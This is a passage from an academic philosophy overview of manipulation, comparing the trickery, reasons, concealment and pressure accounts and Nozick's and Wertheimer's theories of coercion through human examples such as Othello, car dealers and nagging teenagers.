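| Belief | Beliefs should be true. | A swindler pretends to be a police officer and asks a woman to withdraw her savings. |
| Belief | People should attend to true beliefs that are relevant to their situation, and only to those. | A charity collector doesn't mention how much of the money goes on overheads and large salaries. |
| Desire | Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. | Students condition a lecturer to move towards the door by paying attention only when he steps that way. |
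| Emotion | Emotions should fit the facts. | A man tries to make a friend angry with someone who had no choice about cancelling a picnic. |
| Emotion | Emotions should make things stand out only as much as they matter. | A man reminds his partner that she may lose her job, so that anxiety will make her give in about the holidays. |

Noggle's main example is Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago wants Othello to believe that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful with Cassio, so he drops hints until Othello treats ordinary things as evidence, such as a lost handkerchief that turns up in Cassio's possession. Othello comes to hold a false belief, pays attention to facts that prove nothing, and feels a jealousy that would be appropriate only if Desdemona had been unfaithful. He eventually kills her. Noggle says that Iago does this without lying outright. That isn't quite true of the play, since Iago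 falsely claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief, but the hints would be manipulation even without the lie.

Iago is also a manipulator on the concealment account, because he hides from Othello that he is using him. The two accounts would give different verdicts if Desdemona really had been unfaithful and Iago, knowing this, had used the same hints to get Othello to leave her. Iago would still be a manipulator on the concealment account, because he would still be using Othello in secret, but not on Noggle's account, because he would be leading Othello to the truth.

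A manipulator needn't cause any false belief. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so she learns nothing from the sulking, but her sympathy leads her to give his preference more weight than it should have when it's her turn.

None of these methods is manipulative in itself. Noggle denies that a friend is manipulating you if he describes starving children vividly so that you will feel as much sadness as he thinks their suffering deserves. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own view of what is best is giving therapy, which Noggle calls non-rational counselling. The same technique becomes manipulation when the person using it tries to move the target away from the ideal.

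### Bad reasons and self-interest

Claudia Mills gave a narrower account in a 1995 paper on politics. She wrote that a manipulator tries to change someone's beliefs and desires by offering "bad reasons, disguised as good", while knowing they are bad. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, also quotes Mills's remark that a manipulator judges reasons by their effectiveness, not their quality. One of Mills's examples is a candidate who exaggerates the economic decline that would follow if the other side won.

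But some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Hansel's sulking isn't an argument, good or bad. Noggle makes this objection to Mills, adding that such people are frustrating partly because they have stopped offering reasons.

Dunstan raises the opposite problem, that someone might manipulate another person using only good reasons. Bill and Ben are candidates for the same promotion, but only Bill knows it. Bill gives Ben several good reasons to leave the company, and Ben leaves. Mills has trouble with this case because every reason Bill gave was sound. Noggle can explain it more easily because the promotion was relevant to Ben's decision and Bill deliberately kept quiet about it, as the charity collector did about the overheads.

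Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it is too broad. In her first case, a father who wants his daughter to save her money keeps telling her that her trip to Brazil will make her parents sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. He has manipulated her, because he has caused guilt that he himself thinks excessive. In her second case, an adviser tells a president that invading a country will help him get re-elected, and the president orders the invasion. The adviser knows that the president feels too little guilt and too much self-interest, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice.

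She concludes that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or probably aren't in the particular circumstances. The second condition covers an adviser who secretly works for the president's opponent. Before a debate, the adviser stirs up the president's dislike of the opponent, knowing that voters will notice it and turn against the president. The dislike may usually help the president compete, but here it will hurt him.

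The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits its target. A nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by flirtatiously asking whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation although the medicine is good for him, presumably because giving in to flirtation is not usually a good way to look after oneself. But we could also describe the patient as letting a nurse charm him into following medical advice, which typically is in a person's interest. Whether the case counts as manipulation therefore depends on the description, and the clause needs a rule for choosing one.

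Barnhill also excludes lying and intimidation from manipulation. She admits that she is tacking these exceptions on, and suggests that English may have separate words for these acts because they are so common and distinctive. The dealer who lies about a car's mileage is a manipulator on Noggle's account but not on hers.

### Whose standard counts

People often disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant. An account of manipulation could use an objective standard, the target's own standard, or the influencer's. Noggle chooses the influencer's, while Jason Hanna prefers an objective one.

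Suppose a man stirs up his neighbour's fear of a family because of their race, and sincerely believes the fear is justified. By an objective standard he is trying to produce a faulty emotion, but by his own he is warning his neighbour. Noggle accepts that the man isn't acting manipulatively, and says the same about children who sulk because they really think their wishes matter more than everyone else's. He adds that a sincere racist may behave worse than someone who manipulates by pretending to be one.

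The standards can also differ in the other direction. In the picnic example, Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her for cancelling, although Paul thinks only sadness is called for. Suppose that, unknown to Paul, Mary wasn't forced to cancel but had a better offer. Peter's anger would then be fair. Paul is still acting manipulatively by his own standard, but by an objective standard he has accidentally led Peter to the right emotion.

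Noggle argues for his choice by comparing manipulation to lying, which depends on what the speaker believes and not on what is true. He also argues that people should be able to tell whether they are obeying a rule against manipulation, which they may not be able to do if the rule depends on what is really appropriate instead of what they think is appropriate.

The comparison with lying works well for attempts to manipulate, which are what Noggle defines, but less well for successful manipulation. Someone who says something true while believing it is false has lied but hasn't deceived anyone, because deception requires an actual false belief. If being manipulated is like being deceived, the target's state has to be faulty in fact as well as in the manipulator's opinion. Paul would then have tried to manipulate Peter and failed. The sincere racist still wouldn't be a manipulator, so anyone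 who rejects that conclusion has to abandon the comparison and accept that people can manipulate others without realising it.

Noggle's choice also makes manipulation hard to detect. To know whether Smith is manipulating Jones into anger, we need to know how much anger Smith thinks is right for Jones, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concludes that it's better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame and punishment. This may be sensible advice for friends and families, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether an advertisement is manipulative.

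### Deception and the lever of belief

The traditional definition of deception, which the philosopher James Mahon reviewed in 2007, is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, quotes Thomas Carson's more precise version, under which a person deceives another if and only if he intentionally causes her to believe, or go on believing, something that is false and that he doesn't believe to be true.

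If the trickery account is correct, deception is the kind of manipulation that works on belief. A liar tries to move the target's beliefs away from the truth, as Iago tries to move Othello's emotions away from what the facts warrant. The car seller's paltering is also deception, because he too is trying to produce a false belief.

Cohen thinks the traditional definition of deception is too broad, since someone can intentionally manipulate a person into a false belief without deceiving her. On his view, deception gives a person's judgment false content, while other misleading manipulation impairs her judgment itself.

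In one of Cohen's examples, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. In another, a homeowner makes the house smell of pine before viewings, and buyers overestimate its value. In a third, one shop announces a surcharge for paying by credit card, and the shop next door describes the same difference in price as a discount for cash. Many people wrongly conclude that the second shop is cheaper. Cohen says that nobody in these cases has communicated anything false; pills have to be some colour, for example, and a colour is neither true nor false.

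Cohen does count some wordless acts as false statements. Kant described someone who packs a suitcase in plain view so that others will think he is going on a journey. By convention, packing a suitcase means roughly "I am about to leave", so it can communicate a falsehood. A true sentence with a false implication can too, so Cohen still counts the paltering car seller as a deceiver.

On Cohen's account, a falsehood deceives only if the listener takes it as the justification for her belief. Suppose someone tells you something false and so implausible that you don't take his word for it. You then reason that he would never risk saying it unless it were true, and you end up believing it, as he planned. Cohen says that this is manipulation and not deception. Many people would surely disagree, because the man told you something false in order to make you believe it, and you did.

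Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, reject both halves of Cohen's distinction. They argue that deceiving an uncertain victim requires manipulating her response but not adding a false premise to her reasoning. They also argue that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it. They conclude that deception under uncertainty consists of covert manipulation.

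A double bluff shows why this is plausible. Suppose Ruth and Sam are competing for a job, and Ruth knows that Sam distrusts whatever she says. The interviews start at nine, and she tells him so, expecting him to think they start later. He arrives at ten. Ruth said nothing false, and Sam had good grounds for distrusting her, but it seems clear that she deceived him. Cohen remarks in a note that some double bluffs are deceptions, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that deception requires communicating a falsehood.

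In *Deceiving versus manipulating*, Fallis (2024) answers Cohen with an evidence-based definition of deception. With such a definition, we might ask whether the smell of pine gives buyers misleading evidence about the house or merely puts them in a good mood.

Cohen is inclined to treat deception as a kind of manipulation, though he says nothing important in his argument depends on this. His cases are therefore consistent with the trickery account. The pill company, the house owner and the shopkeeper all try to produce beliefs they think are false, so Noggle would count all three as manipulators whether or not they are also deceivers.

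### Interfering with the response to reasons

A person can still reason while being manipulated. When Irving exaggerates the advantages of his plan or makes Tonya feel guilty about her own, she still thinks about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing he might do to her bypasses her reasoning completely. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason would therefore include an effective subliminal advertisement but exclude Irving's tactics.

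People who hold the reasons account therefore usually say that manipulation damages or misuses the target's reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This contrast fits the robber well, since he makes keeping the wallet much more dangerous but leaves his victim able to think clearly about whether to keep it.

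Later definitions are more specific about what goes wrong. Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that this need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

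Renzo's second possibility covers manipulation that is good for the target. The father whose daughter pretended the dog was stiff had good reason to walk every day, and he did. But he walked for the dog's sake rather than for his own health.

Renzo also uses this account to explain how manipulation treats a person as a mere means. The manipulator exploits the target's ability to make choices and turns it against her, rather than disabling it. In the argument about possible consent, by contrast, the main problem is what the target doesn't know.

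Gorin's version best handles a case that is difficult for the trickery account. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but knows that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk thinks she has manipulated them, although they believed good arguments for a true conclusion. Gorin can agree, because the politician chose her arguments for their effect and would have used bad ones if those had worked better. It is much less clear that she is a manipulator on Renzo's account, because if she protects the environment once in office, it is hard to say how the voters fell short.

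In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Belohrad defends Noggle's account against a challenge from Gorin. Belohrad's view that manipulators always misrepresent their intentions would explain what is wrong with the politician's behavior. She lets the voters falsely believe that she shares their concern, which matters to whether they should trust her with the job. If she told them she only wanted to win, and they voted for her because they liked her policies, few people would say she had manipulated them.

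Klenk's other objection is that manipulators don't always intend their targets to reason badly. A cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to pick it up. He wants them to eat it, but doesn't particularly want them to choose it for a poor reason. Klenk argues that any fault in their thinking is a side effect, so a definition that requires the manager to aim at the fault doesn't apply. Renzo's phrase "in order to" is open to the same objection. One reply is that the manager's plan works only because the pupils choose without much thought, which would make their thoughtlessness part of his means. But if he would be just as pleased for them to stop, read the labels and choose the salad for their health, he isn't relying on a fault. Klenk himself defines manipulation by the influencer's carelessness about whether his method reveals reasons.

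### Health warnings, the Golden Rule and interview suits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three kinds of influence that challenge the view that all non-rational influence is manipulation, because none of them seems obviously manipulative. A graphic warning about smoking may tell smokers nothing they don't already know. An appeal to the Golden Rule may ask someone to imagine how it would feel to be treated as he treats others. People dress up for job interviews, although a suit worn on one day is poor evidence of what someone is like at work.

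One solution is to count some emotional appeals as appeals to reason, since fear is a sensible response to real danger. But we would then have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, and that is nearly the question we started with.

Noggle's account can handle the first two cases. If a health agency thinks smokers know the risks but don't take them seriously enough, a frightening picture may bring their fear closer to the right level. But the agency would be manipulating them if it used a picture of a very rare illness to make them think most smokers get it. An appeal to the Golden Rule draws attention to another person's feelings, which are normally relevant to how we should treat him. It could still be manipulative if the speaker knew the feelings were irrelevant. For example, a student who knows he deserves to fail might try to pass by asking his examiner to imagine how failing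 would feel.

A harder case is an untidy man who buys a suit for his interview and hopes the panel will think he always dresses well. He is trying to cause a belief he knows is false, so on Noggle's account he is acting manipulatively, a judgement most people would find harsh. The best defence is that interviewers know everyone dresses up, so they infer from the suit only that he knows what people wear to interviews, which is true. But this defence works only for an applicant who intends them to infer no more than that.

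This case seems to be a bigger problem for Gorin's account. The man would wear the suit whether or not he was right for the job, so his choice of method doesn't track the panel's reasons for hiring him. If that is enough for manipulation, then nearly every job applicant manipulates the people who interview them.

### Which reasons count

Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reasons account is hard to evaluate until its defenders say which kind they mean.

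The car dealer example shows why it matters whether the reasons are objective. The buyer has heard that the car has low mileage and has no cause for doubt, so she responds perfectly well to the reasons as they appear to her, but not to the reasons the facts give her. If only subjective reasons count, the dealer hasn't interfered with her response to her reasons. Counting objective reasons is more plausible, but it also makes the influencer's intention essential, because an honest adviser with bad information can lead someone just as far from what she objectively has reason to do.

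When the president goes to war to win an election, his adviser has helped him to pursue his own interests while ignoring his moral reasons. This could be manipulation if moral reasons count, but it isn't if only prudential reasons do. Barnhill wanted her self-interest clause to give the second result.

The captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, by contrast, has overwhelming moral reason to say where it is, so an interrogator who plays on her emotions moves her towards what she morally ought to do. If the relevant reasons are moral ones, he manipulates her only if she talks for the wrong reason, for example because he has made her feel guilty about her family's disappointment. If he makes her feel guilty about the people who would die, her guilt is appropriate and she talks for a good reason. It would then be hard to call him a manipulator on either account, although most people probably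 would.

Noggle's later work brings the two accounts closer together. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) defines manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake, and *Manipulation* (2025) develops this as the Mistake Account. The mistake can be adopting a faulty mental state or choosing akratically, which means against one's own judgment about what is best. Noggle's 1996 account already included akratic desires in the form of temptation, but he now uses them to explain how nagging and other forms of pressure work. He also suggests that the Mistake Account could be stated in terms of tracking reasons. The account still has to choose a standard for mistakes, since a choice can be a mistake by one standard and not by another.

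### Verdicts on the seven cases

The table uses Noggle's version of the trickery account, mainly Renzo's and Gorin's versions of the reasons account, and Leturc and Bonnet's version of the concealment account. These writers don't discuss all of the cases, so several verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

| Case | Trickery | Interference with reasons | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber | No. The victim's fear is appropriate. | No. Handing over the wallet is a sensible response. | No |
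| The doctor | No | No | No |
| The car dealer | Yes, though not for Barnhill | Yes, if objective reasons count | Only if he also hides that he is getting the buyer to buy |
| The teenager's guilt trip | Yes, if the teenager thinks the guilt is excessive | Yes, if it is meant to make the parent respond badly to reasons | No, if the parent can see what is going on |
| The trust-building seller | Only if he thinks that the trust or the purchase is unwarranted | For Gorin, yes if he would say the same about a bad product | Yes, if he hides why he is building trust |
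| The subliminal advertisement | Yes, unless the company thinks that viewers should want the drink | Yes, at least for Gorin | Yes, unless the viewer works out what the company has done |
| The friend | No. The friend's need for help is a real reason. | No | No |

The teenager's nagging isn't in the table because it is open and needn't involve any false belief or misplaced emotion, so it fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure.

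The subliminal advertisement is a problem for Noggle's account. If the company sincerely believes its drink is the best thing for thirsty viewers, it isn't trying to give them a desire that it thinks they shouldn't have, so on this account it isn't manipulating them. Noggle accepts this kind of result for sincere advertisers who use non-rational persuasion, but doubts that there are any. Most people who object to subliminal advertising would still object if the company were sincere, because they object to the method. The concealment account explains this objection better.

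The guilt trip is the reverse case. Barnhill points out that the daughter who cancels her trip to Brazil may be fully aware of what her father is doing and how. In that case, his influence isn't hidden from her, but he has still made her feel guilt that she has no good reason to feel.

The father with the volcano book is the reverse case. He deliberately got his daughter to read the book and hid from her that he had done so, so he is a manipulator under Leturc and Bonnet's definition. On the trickery account he isn't one, because her new beliefs are true and there is nothing wrong with her interest in volcanoes.

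## Manipulation as pressure or the exploiting of weakness

According to the pressure account, putting pressure on someone to do what you want is manipulation, provided the pressure isn't strong enough to be coercion. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone therefore manipulates the parent simply by making it unpleasant to keep refusing. Anyone who holds this view has to say where coercion begins.

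### Nozick's conditions for coercion

Most recent work on this starts from "Coercion", a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He considered only coercion that works through the target's own choice, which leaves out dragging someone from a room or locking her in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his six conditions. By these, a robber coerces a passer-by into giving up her wallet if and only if:

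1. He aims to keep her from choosing to hold on to it.
2. He communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim is that if she holds on to it, he will do something that makes this less attractive to her than giving it up.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She gives up the wallet.
6. Part of her reason is to make it less likely that he will do what he said.

Leturc and Bonnet's formula for coercion has no equivalent of the third condition, so it also covers a friend who openly asks for help.

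The last two conditions mean that coercion occurs only if the victim complies, and does so because of the threat. In *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener imagines a victim who thinks the gun is a fake but hands over the money because he pities the robber. On Nozick's account the robber hasn't coerced him. Most theorists agree, though some think of coercion as a technique that a robber uses whether or not his victim gives in.

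### Threats, offers and the baseline

The third condition is the difficult one, because threats and offers both have the form "I will do this if, and only if, you do that." "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual distinction is that a threat would make the target worse off than she would otherwise have been, and an offer would not. Drawing this distinction requires a standard of comparison, which philosophers call the baseline.

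The test compares whichever of the two possible results the target likes less with the baseline. The passer-by would rather not be shot, and people who keep their wallets don't normally get shot, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer would rather have the holiday than go without, but people who don't pay for holidays normally go without them, so the agent is making an offer.

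Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his own example, the choice between these meanings determines whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because a beating would leave the slave no worse off than usual, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, because a beating would leave him much worse off than he should be. If only threats coerce, the first baseline implies that the owner doesn't coerce the slave, which is very hard to believe.

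The previous case seems to support the moral baseline, but the same test gives the opposite pattern in another of Nozick's cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* briefly describes it, a drug dealer tells an addicted regular customer that he won't sell him any more drugs unless the customer assaults somebody.

| Proposal | Result the target likes less | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen |
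|---|---|---|---|
| The slave owner's | A beating | No worse, so an offer | Worse, so a threat |
| The drug dealer's | No drugs | Worse, so a threat | No worse, so an offer |

Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the target prefers when the two baselines differ. The slave would prefer what ought to happen, and the addict would prefer what usually happens, so both are being threatened. Michael Gorr suggested letting the target's preferences decide in every case, but this counts too many proposals as threats. Customers would prefer free electricity, so by this test a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills is threatening them.

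### Wertheimer's moral version

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies mainly on the moral baseline and uses a two-part test. The proposal must threaten to make the target worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and it must leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial, and whether a threat meets it depends on what the threat demands. In Kiener's examples, someone may not commit murder to save his flowers from being trampled, but he may perhaps damage a car to avoid losing an arm.

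This version explains why an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces an employee, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" doesn't. Its critics point to a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot. The officer is entitled to make this threat, so on a moral definition he isn't coercing the gunman, although many people would say that he is, and that he is right to do so. The drug dealer is also a problem for Wertheimer, because refusing to sell someone drugs violates nobody's rights. Wertheimer allows different baselines for different purposes, but he seems to need the moral one to say when coercion is wrong or reduces the target's responsibility.

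The second part of Wertheimer's test matters more for a theory of manipulation. Suppose a teenager says, "I'll sulk all week unless you buy it", and the parent buys the phone to avoid the sulking. Nozick's six conditions all hold, so by those conditions alone this is coercion, though few people would call it that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion stipulates that disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling don't count. Wertheimer can explain why they usually don't, because a parent can reasonably put up with a week of sulking. Since the teenager's threat is then neither coercion nor argument, it counts as manipulation on the pressure account.

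### The middle of the scale

*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the predominant classification in bioethics, which divides influence into rational persuasion, coercion by irresistible threats (or, on a few accounts, offers), and manipulation, which is everything in between. The pressure account defines this middle category more specifically, by how much pressure is put on the target. Rational persuasion exerts none, coercion exerts a great deal, and manipulation falls somewhere between the two.

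One of the earliest versions comes from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor lets a patient know she will be upset if he doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he agrees. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation.

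The patient may not have made any mistake. A good relationship with his doctor is worth something, and he may be right that refusing would damage it. The problem is that the doctor has added a downside to refusing that has nothing to do with whether the drug will help him. This is a good example for the pressure account because accounts based on trickery require a fault in the patient's thinking, and it is hard to identify one here.

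The philosopher Joel Feinberg's "spectrum of force" ranks ways of getting people to act. From most to least forceful, they are compulsion, compulsive pressure, coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He placed the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting him to act somewhere in the region of manipulation or persuasion, so some manipulation might count as forcing. A friend's request for help with moving house fits easily on the scale, but a subliminal advertisement is hard to place because viewers feel no force yet have no opportunity to resist. Handelman's additional scale for lying wouldn't obviously help, since the advertisement need not contain anything false.

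Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) focus more on the influencer's aim. In their account, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer deliberately puts pressure on what he takes to be the "manipulable features" of the target's motivation, and his main purpose is no longer to convince the target in good faith that an action fits the target's own rational assessment of the outcomes. The phrase "manipulable features" makes the definition nearly circular, but it presumably means fears, loyalties and other feelings that someone else can use. Influence becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to refuse.

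Kligman and Culver distinguish coercion from manipulation by something like the second part of Wertheimer's test, without the first. They don't require the influencer to threaten a wrong, or even to threaten anything, if "incentives" includes rewards. Feinberg accepted that offers can coerce. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child, on condition that she sleeps with him. David Zimmerman was stricter. He thought an offer coerces only if the person making it also keeps the target from something better. An island employer who offers starvation wages meets this condition if he prevents the workers from building boats to leave. Some such restriction seems necessary, because a company that offers an engineer ten times her present salary doesn't coerce her, even if it leaves her with no rational alternative to accepting.

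The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that most writers who describe manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. They hold that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation, but perhaps not necessary. A car dealer who lies to a buyer without pressuring him is therefore not a counterexample. A counterexample would be pressure that falls short of coercion and isn't manipulation, such as library fines. Fines make it costly to keep a book too long, and the library intends them to, but nobody thinks that libraries manipulate their borrowers.

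### Rudinow's narrower definition

Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper offers a way to avoid counting library fines as manipulation. He first proposed that one person attempts to manipulate another if and only if he attempts to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

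Suppose an editor needs an article by Friday and tells the writer that if it is late, he will give the space to someone else. Under Rudinow's original thesis, this pressure is attempted manipulation. But the editor isn't relying on anything peculiar to this writer, since any writer would care about losing the space. Now suppose he knows that she has always felt inferior to her sister and can't bear the comparison, so he remarks that her sister never missed a deadline. This may hurt her less than losing the space would, but it seems much more manipulative. Rudinow's final definition distinguishes the two cases, which a scale that measures only the strength of the pressure can't do.

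The definition refers to a "supposed" weakness because it covers attempts. Even if the writer stopped caring about her sister years ago, the editor has still tried to manipulate the writer.

Rudinow's best-known example is harder to fit into his definition. As Noggle quotes it, a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, say they have talked him down, and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him.

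Smith manipulates the police by deceiving them into thinking that he is a suicide risk. He doesn't deceive the officer, who has heard the whole plan in advance, but he leaves him with no workable alternative. In a footnote to *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle accordingly describes Rudinow's conception of manipulation as manoeuvring someone into a situation with very limited options. If Smith also manipulates the officer, as Rudinow thought beyond question, then the officer's weakness must be something like his inability to turn away a man the police have just brought down from a tower. Most of us wouldn't call that a weakness, because taking in such a man is part of the officer's job.

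So a weakness in Rudinow's sense needn't be a fault. Greenspan gives many examples of manipulators taking advantage of good qualities that the target may be proud of, such as politeness, sympathy and a sense of responsibility. A department can ask someone during a meeting to take on a tiresome task, when refusing would look selfish. A student who fails to cope with a course can try to make the teacher feel responsible.

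Even if any trait can be a weakness, the words "unable to resist" keep the definition from covering every request that relies on one. A friend who asks for help with moving house relies on the helper's kindness, but he ordinarily assumes that the helper could say no. If he searched his address book for the one person who never manages to refuse anybody, calling him manipulative would seem fair, even though the request would be the same.

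### Greenspan's hybrid

Greenspan (2003) wrote that cases of manipulation "seem to have a foot in both" coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. She had in mind the behaviourist lecturer whose students reward him with attention when he moves where they want him. He can still speak from his favourite corner, but not to an approving audience. The students are in effect threatening to withdraw their attention, which resembles coercion. He also doesn't realise they planned this, which resembles deception, although nobody has given him a false belief. If he knew the students' blank faces were planned, they would bother him much less.

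The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a theory that manipulation contains both pressure and deception, and objects that either can occur without the other. A group of teenagers might tell a boy, truthfully, that they will think less of him if he doesn't smoke. This is peer pressure, but it creates no false belief. A person can also misdirect someone by steering her attention away from an inconvenient fact, without making any of her options worse. Both seem to be manipulation, so neither element can be necessary.

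These are good objections to a definition, but Greenspan says she isn't setting out conditions for manipulation, and her paper includes cases of open pressure. In one, faculty members at a meeting expect each other to announce their votes before the secret ballot. Nobody is hiding anything, and the expectation makes dissent harder. In another, an administrator always raises serious matters in an agitated rush just before your class. Eventually you notice the pattern and stop agreeing to things on the spot. Greenspan thinks his attempt has failed, but he has still violated your autonomy by distracting you while you think.

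Greenspan proposes that manipulation is objectionable, when it is, because the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over the terms on which someone else chooses, much as companies do when they fix prices. This explains why pressure and deception can provoke the same complaint, and why we are more forgiving when a subordinate manipulates a boss who won't listen to her, since the terms were already unfair. The proposal can't serve as a definition of manipulation, because Greenspan allows that some manipulation is fair, such as hinting that you would like to change the subject.

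### One phenomenon or two?

Several philosophers have followed Rudinow in defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Such definitions fit the examples better than definitions based on only one of the two, but they don't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. The word "manipulation" might turn out to be like "jade", which names two different minerals that people took for one because carvers could use them in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says we should accept that conclusion only reluctantly, after a serious effort to find something that trickery and pressure share.

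Defenders of the "or" can best reply that trickery and pressure both damage consent. Trickery takes away some of the knowledge that Korsgaard thinks consent requires, and pressure takes away some of the power over what happens. A doctor who wants valid consent has to avoid both, and so has good reason to use one word for them. But lying and coercion do the same things more thoroughly, so this reply explains why we group trickery with pressure without showing where manipulation stops.

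According to Noggle's Mistake Account, all manipulation involves a mistake by the target, which in cases of pressure is acting against her own judgement. Michael Cholbi's work on how resistance to temptation wears down suggests how nagging could have this effect. By the twentieth request, a parent who still thinks the phone is a bad idea may no longer have the energy to refuse. But another parent may calmly decide that a quiet house is worth buying the phone for, and Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient may likewise decide that taking the drug is better than upsetting his doctor. Neither has acted against his own judgement. Noggle has to either say that nobody manipulated them or find some other mistake, and neither option is attractive if pressure alone made these cases look like manipulation.

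Marcia Baron (2003) looks for the common element in the manipulator. She describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, in which someone tries too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence what other people do. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, for instance by letting a drunken guest drive home. On this view, tricksters and bullies could share a fault even though their methods differ. As a definition of manipulation, this is too broad, because it also covers people who aren't manipulating anyone, such as a robber, or a man who keeps giving his sister excellent arguments for leaving her job after she has asked him to stop.

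### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers conclude that it was a mistake to search for a single defining feature of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman (1995) argued that "manipulation" has what she called combinatorial vagueness. The term is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, but none of these is necessary or sufficient on its own.

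Cohen (2025) develops this into a theory. He thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see the influencer as operating the target like a mechanism. How well this metaphor fits depends on a cluster of features:

- the influencer intends to work the target in this way
- the influence gets into the target's head
- it exploits a psychological vulnerability
- it isn't transparent
- it has effects the target doesn't want
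- it departs from what people would expect in the situation

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees, so manipulation has no sharp boundary. This gives a plausible account of the teenager example. Nagging wears the parent down and has an unwelcome result, but it is transparent and parents expect it. An undeserved guilt trip intrudes more on the parent's thoughts and feelings and exploits a more personal vulnerability. We should therefore be more confident in calling the guilt trip manipulation, and most people probably are.

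The disadvantage is that the theory is difficult to test, because if someone produces a case of manipulation that lacks one of the features, Cohen can point to the others. A person building a trading system would also have to decide how much each feature counts and what score is too high, which is much of what she wanted a definition to settle.

Others leave open whether a definition is possible and argue that we can manage without one. Sophie Gibert thinks we can answer the important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that when someone complains of manipulation, it is often better to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. A hospital could use this approach to forbid doctors from showing displeasure when a patient refuses, without deciding whether to call this manipulation. Cass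 Sunstein (2025) proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition would be enough, as long as it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

### How the seven cases come out

The verdicts below follow from the definitions, since the sources don't discuss most of these cases. The middle column rests on the assumption that non-coercive pressure is sufficient but not necessary for manipulation, so it can't rule out manipulation when there is no pressure.

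| Case | Pressure is enough | Rudinow's final definition |
|---|---|---|
| The robber | Not on this ground. The pressure is coercive. | No. Wanting to stay alive isn't a weakness. |
| The doctor | Not on this ground. She only informs the patient. | No |
| The car dealer | Left open | Yes, by deception |
| The teenager | Yes, for both the nagging and the guilt trip | Yes, if the teenager expects the parent to be unable to hold out |
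| The trust-building seller | Left open, unless he also presses her to buy | Yes, if he deceives her or treats her trustfulness as a weakness |
| The subliminal advertisement | Left open | Yes, if being open to unnoticed images is a weakness |
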